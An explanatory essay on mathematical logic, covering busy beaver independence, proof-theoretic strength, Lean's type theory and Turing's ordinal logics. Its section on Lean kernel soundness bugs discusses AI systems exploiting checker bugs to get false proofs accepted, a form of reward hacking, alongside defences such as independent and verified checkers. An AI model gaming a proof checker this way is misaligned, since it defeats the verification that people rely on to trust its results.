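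The Paris–Harrington theorem, from 1977, slightly changes the finite form of Ramsey's theorem, which PA can prove. A simple case of Ramsey's theorem is that any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. In general, for any numbers k, n and m, if N is large enough and we colour every n-element subset of {1, ..., N} with one of k colours, then some set H of at least m numbers has all its n-element subsets in a single colour. Paris and Leo Harrington added the condition that H must have at least as many elements as its smallest member. The set {3, 7, 20} meets this condition, but {4, 7, 20} does not. The theorem is still true with this condition, but the N it requires grows faster than any function that PA can prove has a value for every input.

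Both theorems have the form "for every number there is another number such that ...", so neither is a Π1 sentence. Aaronson remarks in his 2016 blog post *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that this is true of all the natural PA-independent statements he knows.

### Friedman's statements

The logician Harvey Friedman has been looking since the 1960s for similar examples that ZFC cannot prove. Many of his statements are about order-invariant graphs. In one version, the points are finite sets of rational numbers, and whether two points are joined depends only on the order of the numbers in them. For example, if {1, 3} is joined to {2}, then {10, 30} is joined to {15}. The statement is that every such graph contains a certain kind of finite collection of points, no two of them joined. It must also contain shifted copies of some of its points, made by adding 1 to each nonnegative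 number in them. With a bound on the size of the numbers, this is a Π1 sentence. Friedman derives it from a large cardinal axiom and says that ZFC does not prove it, although BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* notes that he has not published a proof for the version that Yedidia and Aaronson later used.

People disagree about whether these statements are natural. They mention no formal systems and no infinite sets beyond the rational numbers, which is impressive for such strong statements. But Aaronson finds them "alien" and far from anything he would otherwise have reason to think about, though he wonders whether this only reflects his limited perspective. Friedman also found them by looking for independent statements, whereas Goodstein's theorem was already 38 years old when Kirby and Paris showed that PA could not prove it.

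The logician Solomon Feferman objected instead that to prove such a statement we need only assume that the large cardinal axioms are consistent, in a slightly strengthened sense, not that large cardinals exist. This seems right, but ZFC is still not enough, because it cannot prove that these axioms are consistent either.

### Programs that ZF cannot analyse

Naturalness is partly a matter of taste. A more definite question is how short a program can be before ZFC fails to settle whether it stops. The usual way to measure this is with Turing machines. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and a finite number of states. At each step, the current state and the symbol in the current cell determine what the machine writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. Here is a machine with two states, A and B:

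| State | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

When this two-state machine starts in state A on a blank tape (all 0s), it halts at the sixth step and leaves four 1s on the tape. No other two-state machine runs longer before halting. The busy beaver function BB(n), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes on a blank tape before halting, so BB(2) = 6.

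No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, we would solve the halting problem by running an n-state machine for BB(n) steps, since a machine that has not halted by then never will. The same reasoning makes some values unprovable, as Aaronson explains in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, a survey from 2020:

1. Let M be a machine that goes through all the proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Suppose that M has k states and that ZF is consistent. Then M never halts.
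2. Suppose that ZF proves BB(k) = b for some particular number b.
3. ZF can also verify, by a finite calculation, that M has not halted after b steps.
4. ZF therefore proves that M never halts, which means that it proves Con(ZF). This contradicts the second incompleteness theorem.

The argument also works for every n larger than k, because BB(n) is at least as large as BB(k). ZF proves that BB(k) has some value, but there is no number b for which ZF proves that BB(k) = b. This is what it means to say that BB(k) is independent of ZF. If we added the true value of BB(k) to PA as an axiom, we could prove Con(ZF) in the resulting theory by running M for that many steps.

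### From 7,910 states to 215

The argument does not show how large k is. Aaronson estimates that a direct translation of the search for a contradiction would need millions of states. Yedidia and Aaronson reduced this to 7,910 in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016). Their machine searches for a counterexample to one of Friedman's statements, and this search is much easier to program than logic and set theory. The machine writes a compact program on its tape, then runs it with a built-in interpreter that takes about 4,000 states. It also packs several bits of that program into each state, which is possible because every state specifies which states come next.

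Stefan O'Rear soon found a way to search directly for a contradiction in set theory with fewer states, so later machines do not depend on Friedman's claim. BusyBeaverWiki's history of the record includes these steps:

| States | Date | Found by | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | |
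| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | "Mira" | ChatGPT for the machine, Claude for the formal proof |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer | ChatGPT for the machine, GPT and Claude for the formal proof |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Claude for the formal proof |

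The machine with 215 states is still the record. The last three also have formal proofs in the proof assistant Rocq. These proofs matter because the earlier constructions are long and technical, so small bugs in them would be easy to miss.

Adding the axiom of choice makes no difference here. Many of these machines search for a contradiction in a theory weaker than ZF that also lacks the axiom of regularity, which rules out, for example, a set that is a member of itself. Ligocki and House explain that any contradiction in ZFC can be mechanically translated into one in the weaker theory, so either both theories are consistent or neither is.

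The same is true of machines that have nothing to do with consistency. Within ZF, Gödel defined a restricted universe of "constructible" sets that satisfies all the axioms of ZFC. It has the same natural numbers as the full universe, so the same machines halt in both. If ZFC proves that a machine never halts, ZF proves that it never halts in the constructible universe, and therefore that it never halts at all. Joseph Shoenfield's absoluteness theorem extends this to some statements about infinite sets of numbers.

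Stronger theories do not need much larger machines. In February 2026, Matthew House adapted Wade's 432-state machine to search for a contradiction in ZFC plus an axiom that there are arbitrarily large "subtle" cardinals. This theory is far stronger than ZFC, but the new machine has only 493 states. In the same month, House built a 372-state machine for PA. The 215-state machine for ZF is now the smallest known for PA as well, because PA cannot prove that ZF is consistent either. This suggests that the records reflect programming skill more than the limits of the theories, since PA must fail at the same number of states as ZF or fewer.

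### Where does ZF start to fail?

ZF settles the first five Busy Beaver values: 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting, but nobody could rule out a longer run until an online collaboration completed a proof in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the proof deals with 181,385,789 machines one by one. General methods settle almost all of them, usually by finding a set of configurations that the machine can never leave and that contains no halting configuration. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them runs for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a repeating pattern.

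The proof is in Rocq, whose underlying theory is stronger than ZF, but ZF could formalise every technique the proof uses. The first value that ZF cannot prove is therefore BB(n) for some n between 6 and 215.

Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF does not prove the value of BB(20) and that PA does not prove the value of BB(10). He argued that the search for small machines had only just begun, and that machines with five or six states already raise difficult questions in number theory. In June 2025, BB(6) was shown to exceed a tower of exponents 2^2^2^... whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Aaronson then suggested in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that independence might start at 7, 8 or 9 states, although he admits in the comments that he has no idea. The size of BB(6) is rather indirect evidence for this, because ZF can in principle prove that any halting machine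 halts, however long it runs, and the difficulty lies entirely with machines that run forever.

Some six-state machines probably do run forever, but it is hard to see how to prove it. One of them, called Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by 3/2, rounding down:

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, ...

It halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, it will almost certainly never halt. But as of mid-2025, nobody had been able to prove that.

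AI systems have begun to help with such machines. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), credits AI solvers with much of that September's rise in solved six-state machines. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) reports that a system from Google DeepMind and Cambridge found and proved rules describing the behaviour of 11 others. It is still unknown whether those 11 machines halt. The question could be undecidable in ZF, or just difficult.

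Even if Aaronson is right that PA does not prove the value of BB(10), the machines that PA leaves undecided may be extremely rare. There are about 10^32 machines with ten states, and the value of BB(10) is unprovable in PA if even one of them runs forever and PA cannot prove that it does.

### The record of famous problems

Many famous conjectures are equivalent to the claim that a particular Turing machine never halts. A machine with 25 states is enough for Goldbach's conjecture. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 15-state machine for Paul Erdős's conjecture that every power of 2 above 256 has a digit 2 when written in base 3. If ZF cannot decide whether some 20-state machine halts, that machine is smaller than the one for Goldbach's conjecture.

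The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, does not look like a statement about a program. It says where a certain function of complex numbers is zero, and it has important consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. But Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it holds exactly if every whole number n ≥ 1 satisfies

σ(n) ≤ H + e^H · ln H,

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and H = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. A program can check this for one n after another, so the hypothesis is a Π1 sentence. Yuri Matiyasevich, O'Rear and Aaronson used a different equivalent statement to build a 744-state machine that halts only if the hypothesis is false.

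It was long unclear whether ZFC settles the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in the proof assistant Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how several independent programs checked it. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's theory is somewhat stronger than ZFC, but there is no particular reason to think the proof needs the extra strength. Two months earlier, OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that Portfolio's *Történelmi pillanat* (2026) describes as ninety years old.

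Many people also suggested that P versus NP might be independent. The problem asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Aaronson surveyed this possibility of independence in 2003. A 1992 result by Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi gives one reason for doubt. Roughly, the known methods could prove P ≠ NP independent of PA only if P ≠ NP were almost false, meaning that these problems had nearly fast algorithms. P versus NP is still open, but after the Riemann proof, prediction markets put the chance that someone would settle it before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier, as thezvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

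These successes show that a problem can remain unsolved for 167 years without being independent of the usual axioms. They are weaker evidence of how common independence is. Mathematicians choose problems partly because they hope existing methods will help, so famous conjectures are not a random sample of short questions. The list of solved problems also excludes any conjecture that ZFC cannot settle, unless somebody goes beyond ZFC. Such a conjecture stays open and looks just like one whose proof nobody has found yet.

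Independence is also very hard to prove for questions of this kind. The method Paul Cohen used in 1963 for the continuum hypothesis adds new sets but no new natural numbers, so it cannot change whether a machine halts. The usual alternative is to show that a statement implies Con(ZFC), as Friedman tries to do, but there is no obvious way to derive Con(ZFC) from Goldbach's conjecture.

As the Riemann proof suggests, the length of proofs is another limit, and it may matter more in practice. No computable function of a sentence's length gives an upper bound on the length of its shortest ZFC proof, if it has one. With such a function, a program could decide whether any sentence is provable in ZFC by checking every proof up to the bound, and no program can decide this. Some short theorems therefore have no ZFC proof that would fit in the observable universe. A machine with limited memory can't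 prove such a theorem in ZFC any more than it can prove an independent sentence, but a stronger theory may have a much shorter proof.

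## How strong a theory do mathematics and AI theorem provers need?

A weaker theory leaves more questions open, but it also makes fewer assumptions that could be wrong. A few theories are so weak that Gödel's theorems don't apply to them. These are too weak to serve as a foundation for mathematics, but most of mathematics seems to need much less than ZFC.

### Theories that escape Gödel's theorems

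Presburger arithmetic describes the natural numbers with addition but without multiplication. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger, a student of Tarski's, proved that it is complete, so a program can settle any sentence in its language by searching for a proof or a refutation. For example, one sentence states that every number above 7 is a sum of threes and fives:

for every x > 7 there are a and b with x = a + a + a + b + b + b + b + b.

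Repeated addition can express multiplication by a fixed number, but not the product of two variables. Every set of numbers definable in this language eventually follows a repeating cycle, as the even numbers do. The squares and the primes never do, so the language cannot define them or express Goldbach's conjecture. It also cannot code proofs as numbers, so it has no sentence expressing its own consistency.

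Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that, for some constant c > 0, any program that decides these sentences needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentence of each large enough length n. They showed that the shortest proofs can be that long too. So even a complete theory may be useless for a particular question, because the proof of the answer may be too long to write down.

Tarski's theory of the real numbers has both addition and multiplication. His method removes "there is" and "for every" one at a time until only comparisons between particular numbers are left. For example, it replaces "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" with the equivalent condition b² − 4c ≥ 0. The theory covers elementary geometry, but any set of real numbers it can define consists of finitely many points and intervals, so it cannot define the whole numbers. If we add the sine function, we can define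 them using the points where the sine is zero, and incompleteness returns. The standard method for Tarski's theory, which George Collins published in 1975, takes time doubly exponential in the number of variables.

Programs that verify software and hardware use both theories every day, for example to check that an array index stays within its bounds. But neither can express in general that a program halts.

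The logician Dan Willard found theories that are incomplete but escape the second incompleteness theorem, because they prove a form of their own consistency. Their basic operations are subtraction and division, and they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Multiplication matters because repeated squaring produces huge numbers quickly. Starting from 2, squaring n times gives a number with about 2^n binary digits, whereas doubling n times gives only about n digits. Roughly, the usual proof of the second theorem requires a theory to prove that some very long codes exist, which Willard's theories cannot do without multiplication.

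Each of Willard's theories contains an axiom stating that the theory, including this axiom, is consistent. In a stronger theory, such an axiom would lead to a contradiction. Even in Willard's theories, the axiom covers only proofs that don't use lemmas. To cover ordinary proofs, Willard also had to give up the claim that every two numbers have a sum.

These theories can still include all of PA's Π1 theorems, suitably rephrased. But a reasoner using one of them could not prove that n² exists for every n, so it could not prove that a program taking n² steps always finishes. We believe the consistency axiom only because Willard proved, in a stronger theory, that his theories are consistent.

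### How much do ordinary theorems need?

Elementary function arithmetic (EFA) is a fragment of PA that can prove that x^y always exists, but not that every tower of exponents does. Friedman conjectured that EFA proves every theorem about only finite objects published in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. nLab's *effects of foundations on core mathematics* points out that this would mean PA proves Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

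This is surprising because Andrew Wiles's proof relies on work by Alexander Grothendieck's school, which assumed sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. But the assumption was mostly a convenience. According to nLab, Colin McLarty has shown that a theory much weaker than ZFC is enough for the school's main seminar notes, and Angus Macintyre has been working on a direct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in PA. Friedman's conjecture is still open.

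Reverse mathematics, which Friedman started in the 1970s and Stephen Simpson developed, gives more systematic evidence. To find out which axioms a theorem needs, researchers try to derive the axioms from the theorem. They use theories about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, with real numbers coded as such sets. The weakest of the five main systems, RCA₀, guarantees the existence of little more than the sets for which a program can decide membership. A stronger one, ACA₀, guarantees a set for every property that a formula of arithmetic can define.

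ACA₀ is exactly what is needed to prove that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers has a limit. Suppose all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let aₙ be the sum of 2^(−k) over those of the first n programs that halt within n steps, where k is the program's number. The sums never decrease and never exceed 1, so by the theorem they have a limit L. To find out whether program k halts, we can use L to find an n ≥ k with L − aₙ smaller than 2^(−k). If program k has not halted within n steps, it never will, because halting later would add 2^(−k) and take the sum above L. L therefore encodes the solution to the halting problem, which no program can compute, so RCA₀ cannot prove the theorem. A similar argument derives all the axioms of ACA₀ from the theorem.

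ACA₀ proves the same sentences about natural numbers alone as PA does, so a large part of calculus needs no stronger arithmetic than PA. RCA₀ proves many other theorems, and most of the rest studied so far are equivalent to one of the four stronger systems. All five systems are far weaker than ZFC.

The graph minor theorem is one exception. It states that, in any infinite list of finite graphs, we can turn some graph into an earlier one by deleting points and edges and shrinking edges to points. Friedman, Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour showed in 1987 that even the strongest of the five systems cannot prove it. Other theorems need ZFC's axiom of replacement, under which applying a definable function to every member of a set gives another set. The best-known example is a theorem about infinite games, and nLab lists a newer one about certain topological spaces. Reverse mathematics also covers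 only objects that sets of natural numbers can code, which excludes arbitrary functions on the real numbers, for example.

Science uses only a small part of mathematics. Feferman argued in the early 1990s that all, or nearly all, of the mathematics science applies can be done in a theory that proves nothing about arithmetic that PA cannot. Some philosophers argue that we should believe in mathematical objects because science needs them. If Feferman is right, that argument does not support most of ZFC. The mathematician Nik Weaver has similarly argued that ordinary mathematics does not need ZFC, and he rejects its assumption that an infinite set has a set of all its subsets.

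Commenters on the forum LessWrong have likewise argued that no physical or practical decision an AI makes is likely to depend on anything as strong as ZFC. This is plausible for the conclusions an AI needs, but it does not follow that the AI should look for proofs in a weak theory.

### Stronger theories have shorter proofs

In 1936 Gödel announced that a stronger theory can make some proofs enormously shorter. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later gave a simple proof of a general version. Let T be a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic, and let A be a sentence that T does not prove. Then for every computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of T has a proof of some length n in T + A but no proof of length f(n) or less in T. The argument goes as follows:

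1. Suppose that f is an exception (we can assume that f never decreases). Whenever T + A proves a theorem of T in length n, T then has a proof of length at most f(n).
2. For any sentence B, T + A has a short proof of "A or B", because A is an axiom. We can work out how long this proof is.
3. We can therefore decide whether T proves "A or B", by checking every text up to the length that f allows.
4. But T proves "A or B" exactly if T + not-A proves B. So we can decide which sentences T + not-A proves.
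5. T + not-A is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, and no program can decide which sentences such a theory proves. So f cannot exist.

For example, A can be Con(T). ZFC proves Con(PA) and PA does not, so for any computable function f, some theorem of PA has a ZFC proof of some length n but no PA proof of length f(n) or less.

The philosopher George Boolos gave an example in 1987. His premises define a very fast-growing function f and state that 1 has a certain property, and that x + 1 has it whenever x does. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has it. In ordinary logic, without a principle of induction, a proof more or less has to count up to f(5, 5), and the number of symbols it needs is larger than an exponential tower of 65,536 twos. If we can also reason about sets of numbers, the proof takes about a page.

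Similar gaps exist even between theories that prove the same arithmetic sentences, such as ACA₀ and PA. Some of these sentences have proofs in ACA₀ that are shorter than any in PA by more than any fixed number of exponentials.

This is a good reply to the claim that weak theories are enough, but it is not decisive. Logicians designed the examples to show the effect, and nobody knows how often it matters in ordinary mathematics. The history of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that strong assumptions have a more modest benefit: they make proofs easier to find and organise, even when someone can later remove the assumptions. An AI system with limited time would also benefit, as long as the stronger theory is sound.

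### Lean's universes

Many AI provers work in Lean. The theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Leonardo de Moura created the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that programs are correct, and that OpenAI used Lean to formalise its Navier–Stokes results. A Lean (2026) presentation lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that use it.

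Lean's theory is a type theory, not a set theory. Every object has a type. For example, the number 3 has the type Nat. A proposition is also a type, and a proof of the proposition is an object of that type. To check a proof, Lean's kernel works out the type of the object and compares it with the proposition.

Types also have types. A single type of all types would lead to a contradiction, much as a set of all sets does, so Lean has an infinite series of types called universes. Nat belongs to Type 0, Type 0 belongs to Type 1, and so on. Another universe, Prop, contains the propositions.

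The sets that correspond to these universes are very large, and a comparison with finite sets shows how large. A finite set has only finitely many subsets, and combining finitely many finite sets gives another finite set, so these operations never produce an infinite set from finite ones. An inaccessible cardinal κ is an uncountable size that the same operations cannot reach from smaller sets. If a set is smaller than κ, so is the set of all its subsets, and combining fewer than κ sets that are each smaller than κ gives a set smaller than κ.

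If κ is an inaccessible cardinal, the sets built before stage κ satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. ZFC plus the axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists therefore proves Con(ZFC). So if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove on its own that an inaccessible cardinal exists. Inaccessible cardinals are nevertheless among the smallest large cardinals.

Write ZFC + n for ZFC with an axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. Two older results compare Lean's theory with these theories:

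- Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to build a model of set theory inside a type theory like Lean's. With the axiom of choice, n + 2 universes besides Prop are enough for a model of ZFC + n. With just two universes, we therefore get a model of ZFC and a proof of Con(ZFC).
- Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis goes the other way, building a model of Lean in set theory. As Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, summarises it, Lean is consistent relative to ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals for each n. Every Lean proof mentions only finitely many universes, so some finite n is enough for it.

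The thesis is about Lean 3, and its proof does not directly cover some features of Lean 4. Carneiro also reports an error in one of the thesis's technical lemmas, but there are other ways to reach the main result.

*CIC + EM + Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) proves Con(ZF) in Lean without the axiom of choice, using only Prop, two further universes and the assumption that every proposition is true or false. Many people had expected Lean without choice to be much weaker than ZF, because it is hard to get the axiom of replacement this way using Werner's method, which represents a set as a tree whose branches are its members. Replacement needs a function that produces a set for each member, and in Lean a proof that exactly one suitable set exists does not by itself provide that set. Carneiro expects his proof to carry over to Rocq.

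Claude models wrote most of the 2,000-line formal proof. Carneiro notes that several earlier arguments were wrong, and that one gap was found only through formalisation. It is still unknown whether Lean with all its universes is as strong without choice as with it.

The strength of Lean with choice is also easy to misstate. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, compare it with "ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals". There are two theories that this might mean:

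- The first has infinitely many axioms, stating that there is at least one inaccessible cardinal, that there are at least two, and so on.
- The second has a single axiom, stating that there are infinitely many.

The second theory is stronger. It proves that for every n, ZFC + n is consistent. Any contradiction in the first theory would use only finitely many of its axioms, so the second theory also proves that the first is consistent.

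Bresolin and Mamino prove that Lean and the first theory have the same theorems about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Their wording suggests the second theory, but their proof works only for the first, because it assumes that some finite number of inaccessible cardinals is enough for any given proof in set theory. The result can't hold for the second theory if that theory is consistent. If it did, Lean would prove that the first theory is consistent, so the first theory would prove its own consistency, contradicting the second incompleteness theorem.

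### Accepting a Lean proof without accepting Lean

There is no general way to turn Lean proofs into ZFC proofs, even for statements about numbers, because Lean proves Con(ZFC). But a mathematician who accepts ZFC and has doubts about inaccessible cardinals can still learn a lot from a Lean proof.

To trust a Lean proof of a Π1 sentence, such as the Riemann hypothesis, one only needs to believe that Lean's theory is consistent, because if it is, it proves no false Π1 sentences. So someone who thinks that inaccessible cardinals don't exist, but that assuming them causes no contradiction, can still accept a Lean proof of the hypothesis.

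The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, which means that for every number there is a larger one that starts such a pair. A consistent theory can prove a sentence of this form even if it is false, so a proof of the conjecture in a consistent theory does not guarantee that it is true. Bresolin and Mamino use the conjecture to explain why it is not enough to know that Lean and a set theory are equiconsistent, meaning that each is consistent if the other is. ZFC and ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) are also equiconsistent, but the second theory, like PA + ¬Con(PA), is not sound.

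Their theorem gives a better reason to accept such proofs. If Lean proves the twin prime conjecture, so does ZFC + n for some n, and anyone who thinks ZFC + n is right about arithmetic should believe the conjecture. In principle, a program could also translate the Lean proof into set theory for a separate checker to examine. Bresolin and Mamino say that building this translator would take considerable work, and they are not sure it would be practical.

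Someone who accepts only PA can verify that a Lean proof is valid, since this is a finite calculation. If the proof is of a Π1 sentence, PA then proves that the sentence is true if Lean's theory is consistent. For example, if we had a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and someone found a counterexample, we could mechanically combine the two to get a contradiction in Lean's theory, which would be an even more remarkable discovery than the counterexample.

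### Are the axioms or the checker more likely to be wrong?

All of this assumes that the proof checker works correctly. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and set theorists have studied cardinals much larger than inaccessible ones for decades. Bugs in proof checkers, by contrast, are not unusual. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs, which let a checker accept false theorems, in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Nobody reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, but people found several in Lean 4 in July 2026.

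On 22 July, Lean's release notes (2026) announced a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean lets a file run its own programs while constructing proofs, and a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any statement. This was not especially alarming, because such programs already had simpler ways to cheat if they ran alongside the kernel. The bug did not affect Comparator, the recommended protection, which extracts the finished proof and checks it separately against a trusted statement of the theorem.

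Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that if we start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, we eventually reach 1. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions. Lean's front end checks that part, but a program can bypass the front end and send a definition directly to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix an hour later. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's theory.

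This bug was more serious because the false proof could get through Comparator too, as Lean's note of 28 July (2026) acknowledges. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes as an independent checker written in the programming language Rust. Nanoda checked the part that the kernel had skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept the bad expression there. Its developer had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. According to the *Postmortem*, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

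Lean's August 2026 release notes list five fixes for soundness bugs, including the two described above, and a sixth for a possible one. Two of the five bugs could get past Comparator. Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead users. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct because of an error in a function that cuts up strings of text.

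On this evidence, a false theorem is much more likely to come from a faulty checker than from inconsistent axioms. The risk is still small for proofs written in good faith, because most of these bugs appear only with very unusual constructions. The risk is larger for an AI system whose training rewards it whenever a checker accepts its proof, because exploiting a bug may be easier than proving a hard theorem.

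In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026), two people who work on formal verification, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts such a proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and nobody finds the flaw for at least 48 hours. He argues that training of this kind regularly produces models that cheat. Thomas also expects models to cheat, but thinks their tricks will be fragile. For example, the definition behind the false Collatz disproof causes an error when written as ordinary source code.

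The bet also covers a valid proof whose formal statement does not quite mean what people think it means. No kernel can detect this mismatch, and making the axioms stronger or weaker would not help.

One remedy for kernel bugs is to check important proofs with several independent programs. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, compares such checkers, and its *Test "nested-unused-param"* turns the Collatz bug into a standard test. Two checkers help less if they share code, or if someone looks for an invalid proof that both accept. Both the kernel and nanoda accepted the Collatz disproof, but only because each had its own bug, and exploiting two bugs in one proof is harder than exploiting one.

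Another remedy is to prove that a checker is correct. Lean4Lean is a checker written in Lean that can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Carneiro has proved that its main functions follow Lean's rules, assuming some unproved conjectures about those rules. While attempting one of these proofs, he found a soundness bug in the official kernel. When an expression was nested too deeply, a counter overflowed, and the kernel treated a variable as a constant.

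The verification does not yet cover the kind of type definition that the Collatz disproof exploited, and Lean4Lean had the same bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* explains that Lean4Lean is a direct adaptation of the official kernel, so it probably shares other bugs.

Even a complete verification would show only that the program follows Lean's rules, not that the rules are consistent. If Lean is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Such a proof requires a stronger theory, such as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals.

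Kumar also co-authored Candle, a verified checker for higher-order logic, which is weaker than ZFC. Anyone who accepts ZFC can therefore accept a proof that both the program and its logic are sound, which is one practical advantage of a weaker theory.

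## What is gained by adding a theory's own consistency as an axiom, again and again?

If a consistent theory T cannot prove Con(T), the obvious repair is to add Con(T) as an axiom. This settles some open questions. For example, ZF with Con(ZF) added proves that the 215-state machine never halts. But the new theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so we have to repeat the repair. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing studied what happens if we continue past every finite number of repeats.

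### Past every finite stage

Start with PA and add one axiom at a time:

- T(0) is PA.
- T(1) is T(0) + Con(T(0)).
- T(2) is T(1) + Con(T(1)), and so on.

PA is sound and each new axiom is true, so all these theories are sound. Combining all their axioms gives a theory T(ω), which proves the consistency of every T(n). But a program can list the axioms of T(ω), so the second incompleteness theorem applies again, and T(ω) does not prove Con(T(ω)). Adding that sentence gives T(ω + 1), and continuing in the same way gives T(ω + 2) and eventually T(ω·2).

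The labels are ordinals, which also appeared in the proof of Goodstein's theorem. An ordinal describes the length of an ordering in which you can't keep moving to earlier items forever. The usual order of the natural numbers has length ω. Moving 0 to the end gives 1, 2, 3, ..., 0, which has length ω + 1. The even numbers followed by the odd numbers have length ω·2.

The axiom Con(T(ω)) has to refer to T(ω) by some finite description, in practice a program that lists its axioms. A machine therefore needs a notation for each infinite ordinal, and the notation contains a program. Welch's *Truth and Turing* explains the standard system, due to Stephen Kleene:

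- 0 is a notation for the ordinal 0.
- If a is a notation for an ordinal, suc(a) is a notation for the next one.
- If a program e outputs a notation for each input 0, 1, 2, ..., and each output comes later in the system than the one before, lim(e) is a notation for the first ordinal after all of them.

The theory for suc(a) is T(a) + Con(T(a)), and the theory for lim(e) combines the theories for all of e's outputs. Each finite ordinal has one notation, but ω has infinitely many, because many programs output an increasing sequence of finite numbers.

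### Turing's trick

Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence there is a notation for ω + 1 whose theory proves it. So if Goldbach's conjecture is true, we can prove it just after the first infinite stage. This sounds like a way around incompleteness, but the proof depends on a trick. Write a program e that takes a number n and checks every even number from 4 to n. If they are all sums of two primes, e outputs the ordinary notation for n. If one of them is not, e outputs suc(lim(e)). (As before, a program can refer to its own text.) Then:

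1. Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture is false. From some input on, e outputs suc(lim(e)), so T(lim(e)) includes all the axioms of T(suc(lim(e))).
2. One of those axioms is Con(T(lim(e))). So T(lim(e)) proves its own consistency, which means that it is inconsistent.
3. Therefore, if T(lim(e)) is consistent, Goldbach's conjecture is true. PA can prove this.
4. T(suc(lim(e))) has Con(T(lim(e))) as an axiom, so it proves Goldbach's conjecture.

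If Goldbach's conjecture is true, e outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and suc(lim(e)) is a notation for ω + 1. If the conjecture is false, suc(lim(e)) is not a notation, and its theory is inconsistent. We would have to know that the conjecture is true before we could trust the theory that proves it.

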